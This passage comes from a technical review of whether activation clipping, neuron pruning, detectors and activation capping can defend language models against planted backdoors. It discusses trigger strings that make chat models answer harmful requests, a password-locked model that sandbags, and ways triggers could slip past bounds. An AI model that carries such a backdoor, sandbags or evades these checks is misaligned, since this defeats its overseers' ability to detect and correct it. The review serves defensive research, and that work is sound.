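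Zani tested clipping directly on a finished model, RecurrentGemma-2B, in the University of Groningen bachelor's thesis *Exploring the Behavior of Outlier Channels in Hybrid-LLM Architectures*. The model is a decoder that combines attention with recurrent blocks, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The experiment used 32-bit numbers, which avoids the rounding that complicated Kaliaperumal's test on BERT.

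Zani first recorded activations at 26 points in each layer on Wikipedia text. A channel counted as an outlier if its average lay far from the averages of the other channels at the same point. The defense-like step then limited each outlier channel to

μ_c − kσ_c ≤ a ≤ μ_c + kσ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the channel's own mean and standard deviation, and left all other channels alone. With a cutoff of six standard deviations, 2,464 of about 1.5 million channels qualified as outliers. Lower thresholds apparently clipped more channels as well as clipping each one more tightly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

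| Benchmark | Guessing | No clipping | k = 6 | k = 4 | k = 3 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 67.3 | 48.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 43.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 53.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25 | 31.4 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 25.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | about 0 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
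| GSM8K (math word problems) | about 0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Moderate clipping did modest damage on most benchmarks, whereas zeroing caused Llama models to collapse. Zani recommends a threshold between four and five standard deviations and writes that, at four standard deviations, five of the six benchmarks keep at least 95% of their original score. By the thesis's own figures, only four benchmarks do, because TriviaQA keeps 88%.

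The method selects channels by their average value, so it may miss a channel that spikes at only one token in thousands. The thesis is therefore better evidence about outlier features than about massive activations. RecurrentGemma also uses much less attention than a Llama model, and it may depend less on attention sinks.

### Which abilities fail first

Zani concludes that arithmetic and factual recall are more fragile than common sense. Clipping at three standard deviations cut the original score by 62% on GSM8K and 38% on TriviaQA, but by only 3% to 4% on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

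Part of this gap comes from the format of the tests. A model can get a quarter or half of the answers right on a multiple-choice benchmark by guessing, but it must produce its own answers on GSM8K and TriviaQA. Counting only the score above chance, the model lost 45% on MMLU at three standard deviations, more than on TriviaQA. It lost 13% on WinoGrande and 6% on HellaSwag. Common sense still held up best. TriviaQA and MMLU together now support the contrast with factual knowledge, but the model lost only 10% on ARC-Easy, which also requires some science knowledge.

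The arithmetic result is also less certain than its percentages suggest. RecurrentGemma solved only about 74 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems before clipping, 68 with clipping at six standard deviations, and 52 at four. The drop from 74 to 68 could easily be chance. A stronger model would give a better measure of how clipping affects mathematics.

*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports concentrated large values in the queries and keys of several modern language models, but not in the value vectors. Disrupting these large values mainly harmed the models' use of information in the prompt and had much less effect on their recall of facts stored in the weights. Quantization methods that ignored them also caused a pronounced drop in performance on tasks that require understanding the context.

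The location of the outliers could explain why these results differ from Zani's thesis, in which performance on trivia dropped early. Jin and colleagues studied queries and keys, which determine how much weight a model gives each token in its context. In RecurrentGemma, 52% of the outlier channels were in feed-forward blocks and only 4% in attention, so Zani's clipping mostly affected computations outside attention.

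A single outlier channel can matter greatly for one task and little for another. In Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuned BERT, disabling channel 308 lowered the score for judging how similar two sentences are by 23.4 points, but the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical by only about 2. Disabling channel 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively. A defender who tuned clipping bounds on one kind of task could therefore miss serious damage on others.

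## How large a trigger's effect is inside the model

A clipping defense assumes that a trigger makes some activations unusually large. In image classifiers, only some triggers do this. In language models that generate text, researchers have traced triggers from input to output in detail but have rarely reported how large the activations are.

Adding a trigger to a prompt shifts the hidden state at a given layer from h to h′. Researchers can measure the magnitude of this shift, h′ − h, its direction, or its causal effect, which is how much the model's output changes when they remove or restore the shift. Magnitude alone does not determine the causal effect, because later layers can amplify a small shift or make no use of a large one.

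Even a large distance between h and h′ doesn't show that either contains large activations. If θ is the angle between them, then

‖h′ − h‖² = (‖h′‖ − ‖h‖)² + 2‖h′‖‖h‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term comes from a change in length and the second from a change in direction. For example, two hidden states of length 100 that point 30 degrees apart differ only in direction, and the distance between them is about 52. Clipping acts on individual entries of h′, so the most useful measurement would be the largest value in each channel with and without the trigger.

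### Where the French trigger takes effect

The Gaperon studies mostly measure causal effects with activation patching. Researchers run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a version of the prompt without a working trigger, and repeat that run with one activation replaced by the saved one. If French becomes more likely, the saved activation carried part of the trigger's effect.

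Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers of the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real ones for comparison. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network for both the French and German triggers. In a 32-layer model this is roughly layers 2 to 8, which is consistent with the layers 3 to 7 that Kulumba and colleagues found for the French trigger in Gaperon-8B.

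Kulumba and colleagues measured the output as a logit difference, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The median was −0.7 without the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens in random order, and +5.5 with the real trigger. They expressed each component's contribution as

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference and the corrupted run has random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. The feed-forward block in the last layer alone recovered about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 recovered about 22%, but this varied widely between prompts.

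A rise from −0.7 to +5.5 multiplies the odds of a typical French token against a typical English one by about 500. This doesn't require large activations. For example, the trigger could change each of the 4,096 entries in the final normalized hidden state by only 0.1. If the weight favoring French over English were 0.015 in size for each entry and had the same sign as the change, these changes would add up to 6.1 of the 6.2 rise.

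When the researchers used common English words instead of noise, corrupting the hidden state at the last trigger token in any one of the tested layers removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens made almost no difference. The effect therefore depends on a token at the end of the prompt, while massive activations usually occur at the first token and at delimiters.

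### A signal that reads as English

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they gave French a probability near zero from layers 17 to 26, and a high probability only at the end of the network. Corrupting the trigger's signal in those middle layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present there.

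The researchers interpret this as a signal at right angles to d, the model's usual direction for French. A probe that relies on d responds to h · d, where h is the model's activation. A shift at right angles to d doesn't change this product, however large the shift is, so the experiment gives evidence about the shift's direction but doesn't limit its size.

The claim that the trigger's signal is at right angles to the French direction is less certain than the failure of the probes. The difference between the French and English versions of a sentence pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger was hardest to detect, the direction varied widely between sentence pairs, so there was no stable French direction to compare the signal with. With only 30 pairs and 4,096 channels, many probes could also have separated the training sentences, and some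 might have detected the trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average output of the attention heads that mattered most for both triggered and natural text across the two cases. The cosine similarity was between 0.13 and 0.80 for the same language and closer to zero for different languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes failed. The signal may therefore pass through the middle layers without the probes detecting it, then use the model's normal mechanism for producing French near the end.

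Because cosine similarity ignores length, this result doesn't rule out abnormally large activations. A head's output could point in the usual French direction and still be ten times its usual length.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

*LLM Forensics* uses sparse autoencoders to divide the activations of two Gaperon models into features. To see whether a feature detects the trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and samples of training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

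At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features reached an F1 of 1.0 in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. For this score, a feature counts as active whenever its value is above zero, so a perfect F1 means that the trigger reliably turns the feature on, though the activation may be slight.

Most of the good detectors had little influence on the model's behavior. One attention feature had an F1 of 1.0, but removing the selected features from its autoencoder didn't reduce the switch to French at all. Removing features from the residual stream had a much larger effect. In the most successful French run, it cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. A similar run for German cut the share from 92% to zero.

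Adding a feature to an ordinary prompt was harder than removing it. The researchers added the feature's direction to the hidden state, scaled by the largest value the feature reached on clean prompts times an adjustable strength. At layer 15, the best French feature made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French, but no German feature from the same set of autoencoders had any effect. Adding one direction associated with a trigger is therefore not always enough to reproduce the trigger's behavior.

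The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers and replaced the model's layer-15 hidden states with the autoencoders' reconstructions. In two of these runs, the replacement reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and zero for German, even with no features removed. An autoencoder trained for a close overall match can miss a small shift with little added error, so this result may be a sign that the triggers cause small shifts. However, an autoencoder can also fail to reproduce a large pattern that was absent from its training data.

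### Harmful prompts that come to resemble harmless ones

Speaking French is normal for Gaperon, so its triggers might have an unusually small effect inside the model. A July 2026 paper, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The triggers included the invented word "BadMagic" and the phrase "Current year: 2024".

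The researchers compared hidden states in Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In layer 1, the two harmful groups were similar. In layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests were farther from the other harmful ones and closer to the harmless ones. In layer 31, the triggered requests had a higher cosine similarity to the harmless requests than to the harmful requests without a trigger.

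This finding about direction suggests that a trigger can work by making the model represent a prompt as an ordinary one. It is weaker evidence about single activations, since two groups can be similar overall while a few channels differ sharply. The comparison also didn't include harmful requests with an unrelated word added, so some of the movement could come from the change in wording.

The defense in the same paper, DeCNIP, does look for neurons that respond strongly to a trigger. It first searches for strings that work as triggers, then compares each neuron's average activation on ordinary prompts, a, with its average on triggered prompts, b. It calls a neuron over-activated if both averages are positive and

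b − a > η and (b − a)/a > λ

where η and λ are chosen thresholds. In some weight matrices, it also selects neurons whose average changes sign, if the change is larger than η. DeCNIP then weakens or removes the selected neurons.

In tests on six models, DeCNIP altered only 0.1% of the neurons and achieved a relative reduction in attack success of more than 95%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. Evidently, a small set of neurons responds to these triggers and matters for the triggered behavior.

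"Over-activated" here means large compared with the neuron's average, not its usual range. Suppose η is 0.5 and λ is 1. A neuron that rises from an average of 0.4 to 1.2 would be over-activated, but if it sometimes reaches 5 on ordinary text, a clipping bound that preserved those values would not change the triggered value. A neuron that rises from an average of −0.3 to 0.4 would also be over-activated, although its magnitude barely changes.

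### Abrupt changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, attribute backdoors to overfitting, as the image defenses do. They look for its effect in the way the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. For each token and layer, they calculate

inconsistency = 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))

where h_l is the token's hidden state after layer l, and then average over tokens.

Researchers tested Llama-2-7B with two triggers, one that steered the sentiment of its answers and one that made it refuse requests. Triggered prompts disturbed the similarity between successive layers in the backdoored models, mainly in the early and middle part of the network. The same prompts made little difference in a clean model. This control is important because any added phrase can change where natural spikes occur.

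The measure doesn't show whether activations became large. If a layer multiplied every entry of the hidden state by ten, the cosine would stay at 1 and the inconsistency at zero. Min and colleagues connect cosine to raw distance by assuming that normalization keeps hidden states at nearly the same length. That assumption doesn't fit the spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B, whose hidden states reach a length of nearly 3,000.

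Ordinary text without a trigger can also produce an abrupt change between layers, because spike tokens change direction when their massive activations appear. If the cosine fell to zero at one spike token in a 20-token sentence, that token alone would add 0.05 to the layer's average inconsistency.

The defense fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples. It makes small changes to the input embeddings that increase the inconsistency, and trains the model to stay consistent despite them. For the sentiment trigger in Llama-2-7B, this cut attack success from 65% to 0.53%, while ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples left it at 21.7%. The result supports the idea that some backdoors depend on unstable processing. It is not evidence that a clipping bound would work, because the training changes the weights and does not limit activation size.

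Min and colleagues also discuss trigger-activated change, a measure from earlier work on image classifiers of how much each channel's activation changes when the trigger is added. They didn't calculate it for their language models. Doing so would have provided the missing magnitudes of the trigger's effect, at least as a first step toward testing a bound for each channel.

### Raw distance against cosine distance

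The best side-by-side test of magnitude and direction is in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026). They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's hidden states on ordinary chat prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy imitates the suspect's normal behavior without learning the backdoor.

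The detector then gives both models the same prompt and compares their hidden states at its final token. It has two scores:

raw score = Σ_l ‖c_l − s_l‖

cosine score = Σ_l [1 − cos(c_l, s_l)]

where c_l and s_l are the hidden states of the copy and the suspect at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy didn't learn.

The team tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each, including four it had poisoned itself. The table shows how far triggered prompts scored above harmless ones, in standard deviations of the harmless scores.

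| Trigger | Raw distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 40.4 | 204.3 |
| Openly racist prompt | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| Signs of acute emotional distress | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Policy question from a self-described federal employee | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| A fixed deployment marker | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 67.5 | 205.1 |
| A memorized string (first model) | 28.0 | 64.6 |
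| A memorized string (second model) | 34.4 | 95.1 |

Cosine distance separates the triggered prompts more sharply in every row, but raw distance also detects them all. These scores compare two models on the same prompt, so they do not measure the trigger-driven shift, which compares one model on two prompts. They also depend on how much the harmless scores vary, so a modest difference can be many standard deviations from normal if those scores are very consistent.

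For the Harry Potter model, the average cosine distance across 518 groups of mostly unrelated prompts was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. If the score of 204 uses a similar scale, triggered prompts had a cosine distance of about 0.08. The two models' hidden states would then point about 23 degrees apart, compared with 3 degrees on a typical prompt. A difference this large is easy to detect, but it could occur without any activation leaving its normal range.

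Haselhorst and colleagues give raw distances for a different kind of hidden behavior, in a Gemma-2 model that deliberately answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. The distance between this model and its copy, summed over all layers, averaged 725 across the prompt groups, with a standard deviation of 127. For multiple-choice prompts, it was 11.09 standard deviations above average, which works out to about 2,130, or about three times the average. This total is still not enough to determine the largest value in any channel.

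Cosine distance may do better than raw distance partly because it is unaffected by the length of hidden states, and not only because direction is more informative than size. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, so the last layers dominate a sum of raw distances. Correcting the raw score for the typical length at each layer might improve it.

Raw distance was also often more useful for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The team ranked the 518 prompt groups by each score and checked whether the groups most closely related to the backdoor came near the top. Raw distance gave the better ranking for five of the eight models, the two scores were nearly tied for two, and cosine was clearly better for the Harry Potter model.

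Detection became much weaker when Haselhorst and colleagues used a clean Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models. They write that raw distance then separated triggers more sharply than cosine in every comparison. Their figures support this for the rankings, but cosine still gave the higher score on prompts with the emotional-distress trigger, 3.97 against 3.69.

In a small test on the Harry Potter backdoor, training the suspect model to hide from this detector also made the backdoor less reliable.

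### Backdoors that resemble one another

Backdoors with different triggers and behaviors may change a model in similar ways. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight harmless backdoors in six Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon models. Each trigger was three unusual words. The behaviors were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing one of two fixed sentences, and writing only in capitals or only in lowercase.

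The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which the trigger had no effect on what followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French switch. Training on ordinary text without triggers did not suppress it, so the loss wasn't just a general effect of further training.

To explain this, Bouger and colleagues ran the model on triggered prompts before and after each removal. For every attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how far its output had moved, using either raw or cosine distance. They then compared removals i and j with the Cross Activation Shift Distance:

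CASD = Σ_k |d_i,k − d_j,k|

where d_i,k is the average distance that removal i moved the output of component k. If one removal moves a head's output by 3 and another moves it by 1, that head adds 2 to the total. They found that removing one backdoor could suppress another when the two removals produced similar shifts.

With raw distance, this method measures the size of the change caused by retraining. That would equal the size of the trigger-driven shift only if retraining canceled the trigger's effect exactly and changed nothing else. The comparison also discards direction, so two removals that moved a head equally far in opposite directions would look identical.

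In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted known backdoors in a model that already had an unknown one, and found that the hidden representations of both kinds gathered in the same region. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers then reduced average attack success to 4.41%. Triggers may therefore have a recognizable location inside a model, but a combination of moderate values in many channels can make a location distinctive even if no single value is extreme.

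### The missing comparison with massive activations

As of December 2026, no published study appears to plot triggered activations beside massive activations in the same generative model. The Gaperon models would suit this comparison because the models and their triggers are public. Researchers could record each channel's highest and lowest values on a large sample of ordinary text, then check whether the trigger pushes any channel outside that range.

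*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) provides the closest link between triggers and natural outliers. It studies backdoors that restore knowledge a model was trained to forget. The trigger worked best near the start of the prompt, where attention sinks usually form. According to the paper, this is because trigger tokens in that position attract extra attention and have longer value vectors.

This would let a trigger gain influence through a process that also occurs on ordinary text. But it isn't evidence of a massive activation, because an attention head computes value vectors from the normalized hidden state. A value vector can therefore grow longer when the hidden state turns toward a direction that the value matrix amplifies, even if no entry in the residual stream grows.

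Triggers don't always need such a position. In the Gaperon tests, the Latin words came at the end of an English passage and still worked almost every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the effect of position varied by trigger in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Moving "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the prompt to the end cut attack success from 66% to 18%, but the same move cut it only from 66% to 64% for "Current year: 2024".

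There is stronger evidence that triggers can be detected without having a large effect than that their effect is large. A trigger can be identified by whether features are active, regardless of how strongly, and it can be detected using cosine distance, which ignores the length of the hidden state. Triggered harmful requests also resemble harmless ones, which suggests that a backdoor can operate within familiar patterns of activation.

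Still, these findings don't rule out large values in a few channels. DeCNIP's over-activated neurons show that triggers can raise some activations well above their averages, and Haselhorst and colleagues found raw distances of about 5 to 67 standard deviations above normal. The size of the effect could easily vary with the trigger, the model and how the attacker planted the backdoor. A fixed string that the model has memorized may produce a sharper reaction than a condition such as emotional distress, as it did in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests. No one has measured whether either kind of trigger produces activations larger than the largest ones on ordinary text.

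## Whether a magnitude bound can separate triggers from natural outliers

Researchers have measured natural outliers well enough to calculate how different clipping rules would treat them, even without a side-by-side comparison with triggers, though these calculations are inferences rather than test results.

Take a layer modeled on LLaMA2-7B, with 4,096 channels. In an ordinary channel, values average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. A spike channel looks the same except at the first token of a text, where its value is 2,557. The defender sets the bounds from two clean texts of 2,048 tokens, so the spike channel has two values of 2,557 among 4,096. (Real texts usually have a second, smaller spike at the first period, which the example leaves out.)

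| Rule | Natural spike after clipping | Highest value allowed in the spike channel at an ordinary token | Highest value allowed in an ordinary channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bound of 3,000 | 2,557 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One bound of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three standard deviations, per channel | 171 | 171 | 0.9 |
| Learned interval that preserves clean text | 2,557 | about 2,557 | about 1 |
| Spike channels exempt | 2,557 | no limit | 0.9 |
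| Spike tokens handled separately | 2,557 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### One bound for every activation

The first-token spike in LLaMA2-7B varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141, so a single bound that avoids clipping it must be near 3,000. An ordinary token's hidden state in this example has a length of about 19. A trigger could write 1,000 into one channel of that hidden state without reaching the bound. A bound of 100 would limit the trigger, but it would also clip the natural spikes in every prompt.

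Loose bounds of this kind already work well against hardware errors. A stray particle can flip one bit of a number during a calculation. In the 16-bit format float16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.2 into about 13,100, which a bound of 3,000 would catch. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) argues that such a fault can greatly change the output only if it causes a large deviation where it occurs. This is reasonable for one corrupted number, but it may not apply to a trigger, which can change thousands of activations slightly.

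Engineers first developed this method for image networks, where natural outliers were also less of a problem. In one such network, clean values exceeded the bounds in only 5 of 50,000 cases. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to generative language models. Because these models naturally produce large values, *FT2* clips out-of-range values to the bound instead of replacing them with zero, as some earlier versions did. Across seven models, this reduced the rate of wrong answers caused by injected errors by about 93%.

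The same researchers tested the effect of taking bounds from the wrong data by running OPT-6.7B, with no hardware errors, on questions it normally answered correctly. With bounds taken from tweets, code, translations or chatbot prompts, it lost between 1.09% and 1.81% of its correct answers. The test used only 50 questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but it occurred even with bounds meant to catch only extreme values. A defender who set tighter bounds to stop a trigger would leave less margin above normal activations.

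*FT2* avoids this problem by recording the range of activations while the model produces its first output token, then applying that range to later tokens. This wouldn't work against a backdoor, because the trigger is usually in the prompt, so the activations it causes would widen the bounds.

### Three standard deviations from the mean

Yi and colleagues needed only one value per channel for each text to set the three-sigma ranges in BadActs, because their model was a classifier. A defender who clips a generative model has to set bounds for every token, and the simplest way to set them is to pool the values from all tokens.

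In the example, the spike channel then has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 56, which puts its upper bound at about 171. This bound cuts the natural spike from 2,557 to 171 but still allows a trigger to raise the channel to 170 at any ordinary token. After RMSNorm, the 170 would become about 64, and every other value at that token would shrink to about a ninth of its usual size.

The failure doesn't depend on the size of the spike. Suppose a share p of tokens have the value M in a channel and all the others have zero. Then

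mean = pM and σ = M√(p(1 − p))

The spike lies within k standard deviations of the mean only if

M − pM ≤ kM√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(1 + k²)

M cancels out, so with k = 3 the rule cuts any spike that occurs at fewer than one token in ten. The bound also depends on the length of the clean texts. With one spike per text, it would be 2,557 for texts of 10 tokens, 789 for texts of 100 and 171 for texts of 2,048.

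Raising k doesn't solve the problem. To avoid clipping a spike that occurs once in 2,048 tokens, the defender would have to set k to about 45. That would allow values up to 2,557 in the spike channel and, if the defender used the same k everywhere, up to 13.6 in ordinary channels.

Three-sigma bounds are much better suited to outlier features, whose values are large at most tokens. In the largest model that Dettmers and colleagues studied, the middle half of the values in the most common outlier feature ran from −63 to −45. If all the feature's values follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 13, and the three-sigma bounds are about −94 and −14. Nearly all natural values would fall in that range, and a trigger that pushed the feature to zero or to −150 would put it outside.

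### Intervals learned from clean text

The clipping step in BadActs balances a penalty on wide intervals against a term that preserves the model's outputs on clean text. If w is the list of interval widths in a layer, the penalty is its length, ‖w‖, and its derivative for channel i is

∂‖w‖/∂w_i = w_i / ‖w‖

If two spike channels need intervals 2,600 and 1,500 wide and the other 4,094 channels need intervals 2 wide, then ‖w‖ is about 3,004. The derivative of ‖w‖ with respect to an interval's width is 0.87 for the widest interval and 0.0007 for an ordinary one, so narrowing the widest interval slightly reduces the penalty about 1,300 times as much as narrowing an ordinary one by the same amount.

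The penalty's pressure on each interval is proportional to its width, so under plain gradient descent the penalty alone would shrink every interval by the same percentage, including those of the spike channels. Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, would instead tend to move all the bounds at similar speeds. The spike channels also weaken the penalty on all the others. Without them, ‖w‖ would be 128 and the derivative for an ordinary channel would be 0.016, about 23 times its value with them. The defender could give the penalty more weight to compensate, but that would also increase the pressure on the spikes.

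The other term counteracts this pressure. Nearly every clean text contains a spike, so if an interval cut the spikes and this seriously damaged the model, its outputs would change on almost all clean data. Good tuning could therefore leave the spikes intact, or at least preserve the ratio between them.

A clipping interval wide enough to preserve a massive activation also includes the wide gap between that activation and ordinary values, so a trigger could raise the activation at an ordinary token to any value in that gap without being clipped.

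BadActs shows that clipping activations to an interval can work in a classifier with natural outliers. It removed most of the backdoors from BERT with a modest loss of accuracy, even though BERT-base has two well-known outlier channels. But those channels have abnormal values at most tokens, so a fairly narrow interval can contain them. BadActs also only had to preserve a choice among a few labels. Its success therefore doesn't establish whether clipping can work in a decoder with massive activations.

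### Handling spike tokens separately

The spike channel is hard to bound because one interval has to cover two very different kinds of token. A defender could use a separate interval for each. For the first token in LLaMA2-7B, three standard deviations around the mean would give a range of about 2,134 to 2,980. For ordinary tokens, the range could be −0.9 to 0.9. These bounds would leave the natural spike unchanged and clip a shift of 170 on ordinary tokens. The first token's lower bound would also correct a spike that had disappeared, which an upper bound alone would miss.

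The defender has to know which tokens spike. That is easy for the first token and harder for periods, conjunctions or the occasional ordinary word. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, point out that language models have a fixed vocabulary, so engineers can search it for such tokens. In image models, the outliers occur at background patches that differ from picture to picture, but the outlier tokens still resemble one another. Their average cosine similarity across images was 0.89, compared with 0.26 for normal tokens.

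A defender might recognize spike tokens by their hidden states while the model is running, but a trigger that produced a similar state would then get the looser bounds meant for those tokens. Copying LLM.int8() would create the same problem, because it would exempt the large values that the defender wants to limit. The list of exemptions should therefore come from clean text and stay fixed.

Even if the list of exempt channels is fixed, exempting whole channels leaves them unclipped at every token. In LLaMA2-7B, the defender would exempt only two of 4,096 channels for the massive activations, plus ten for the outlier features if those are exempted too. An attacker who controlled training could teach the model to use one of these channels for the backdoor.

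Exempting tokens from the bound is safer. In a decoder, the first token receives no information from later ones, so a later trigger can't affect it. If every prompt starts with the BOS token, no trigger can affect that token, because its hidden state is always the same. A period is riskier because it can receive information from an earlier trigger, but its spikes limit how much it can pass on. At a period with spikes of 802 and −477, RMSNorm reduces a shift of 100 in an ordinary channel to 6.8, compared with 63 at an ordinary token.

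The defender could also fix the spikes at their average values, which Sun, Chen and colleagues found does almost no harm in LLaMA2. A trigger then couldn't alter them. This requires the right average for each position, because writing 2,557 into the wrong token would create a new spike. The defender would still need bounds for the other activations.

According to Kim and colleagues, earlier quantization work on language models stores the keys and values of a few attention-sink tokens and places them before the text in every attention layer. This greatly reduces the largest activations at the remaining tokens. In a backdoor defense, the defender would compute the stored keys and values before any user text arrives, so a trigger couldn't influence them. The defender could then tightly bound the activations at every token of the user's text.

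A prefix might not remove every spike. Kim and colleagues built a similar method for image models, RegCache, which collects the tokens with the largest activations from 50,000 images, averages their keys and values, and inserts copies into the middle layers. RegCache also has to delete any outlier tokens that still appear, and this step was critical to its performance. In a language model, the same step could delete a period or a conjunction and change the meaning of a sentence. Kim and colleagues developed RegCache for compression and did not test it against backdoors.

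A careful defender could probably keep the natural spikes and still tightly bound all other activations, so massive activations would no longer be the main obstacle. But the defense would still fail against a trigger that keeps each channel within its normal range.

### When every channel stays in range

Such a trigger can still have a large combined effect. Suppose it shifts each of the 4,096 channels by 0.15, half a standard deviation, in a direction perpendicular to the original hidden state. The shift has a length of 9.6, half the length of the hidden state, so it turns the hidden state by about 27 degrees.

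Clipping channels at three-sigma bounds would leave almost all of the shift in place. If the values are normally distributed, about 11 of the 4,096 channels are out of range on ordinary text, and the shift would raise this to about 26. A detector that counts out-of-range channels might pick up the difference.

A bound on the right combination of channels would be far more sensitive. Let v be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the shift, so that each entry is 1/64 or −1/64. The projection h · v adds up the channels with those weights. If the channels vary independently, its standard deviation on ordinary text is 0.3, the same as for a single channel. The trigger, however, changes it by

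4,096 × (1/64) × 0.15 = 9.6

That is 32 standard deviations. The advantage could be smaller because real channels are not independent, but a shift that is unremarkable in every channel can still be extreme along its own direction.

### Activation capping

A recent defense against jailbreaks limits a projection in this way. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from the difference between a model's average activations when it answers as its usual assistant and when it plays other characters. Prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character push it away from the assistant end of this axis. The method, called activation capping, pushes it back with the update

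h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled here to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 10 and the current projection is 4, the update adds 6v to the hidden state and the projection becomes 10. If the projection is already 12, nothing changes. Replacing min with max turns the lower limit into an upper one.

The researchers set τ using 912,000 responses, some from the usual assistant and some in character. Setting it at the 25th percentile of the projections, close to the assistant's average, gave the best trade-off. Capping a single layer had no useful effect. They capped every token at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

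Without a defense, the jailbreak prompts produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers compared many settings on the same kinds of tests and reported the best, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. It still shows that a bound on activations can change a large decoder's behavior without obvious damage.

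Natural spikes may be less of a problem for this method. An entry of v is typically about 1/64 in size, so a spike of 2,557 could add about 40 to the projection, enough to exceed an upper limit suited to ordinary tokens. But removing 40 along v changes a spike token's hidden state, whose length is nearly 3,000, by little more than 1%. The update would do serious damage only if v pointed largely along the spike channels.

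To use capping against a backdoor, the defender needs a direction that separates triggered text from ordinary text. This direction is easy to estimate from examples of the trigger, but a defender who has those already knows the trigger. Lin and colleagues found that known and unknown backdoors gathered in the same region of a model's hidden states, so the defender might find a usable direction by planting backdoors on purpose. The cap would still miss any unknown backdoor that took a different direction.

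Another option is to cap a direction tied to the unwanted behavior. Capping the assistant axis might help against a backdoor that gives the model a hostile personality. It probably wouldn't stop a backdoor that switches the model to French, because a model can act as a normal assistant in French. Capping the usual direction for French could fail too, at least in the middle layers, where Kulumba and colleagues' probes classified the triggered state as English.

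### A bound set in English

A projection must also have the same normal range across the model's legitimate uses. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this for the assistant axis in Qwen3-32B by translating the role-playing prompts and questions and calculating a separate axis for each of 31 languages. Two independent runs in English gave axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969. The other languages' axes had similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili.

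Yoo and colleagues compared each language's normal assistant state with the English limit, averaged over the layers that the original method caps. Only English was above the limit. In the other 30 languages, capping would push the model away from its normal state even when nothing was wrong. The push would tend to be largest for languages with the least text on the web. They did not run the model under the English cap, so how much its answers would suffer is unknown.

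In tests with language-switching backdoors, a defender who sets clipping bounds using English text could damage the model's French and so prevent the trigger from producing fluent French. The attack success rate would fall, but English perplexity would not show the damage. A fair test would also measure how well the clipped model writes French when a user asks for it.

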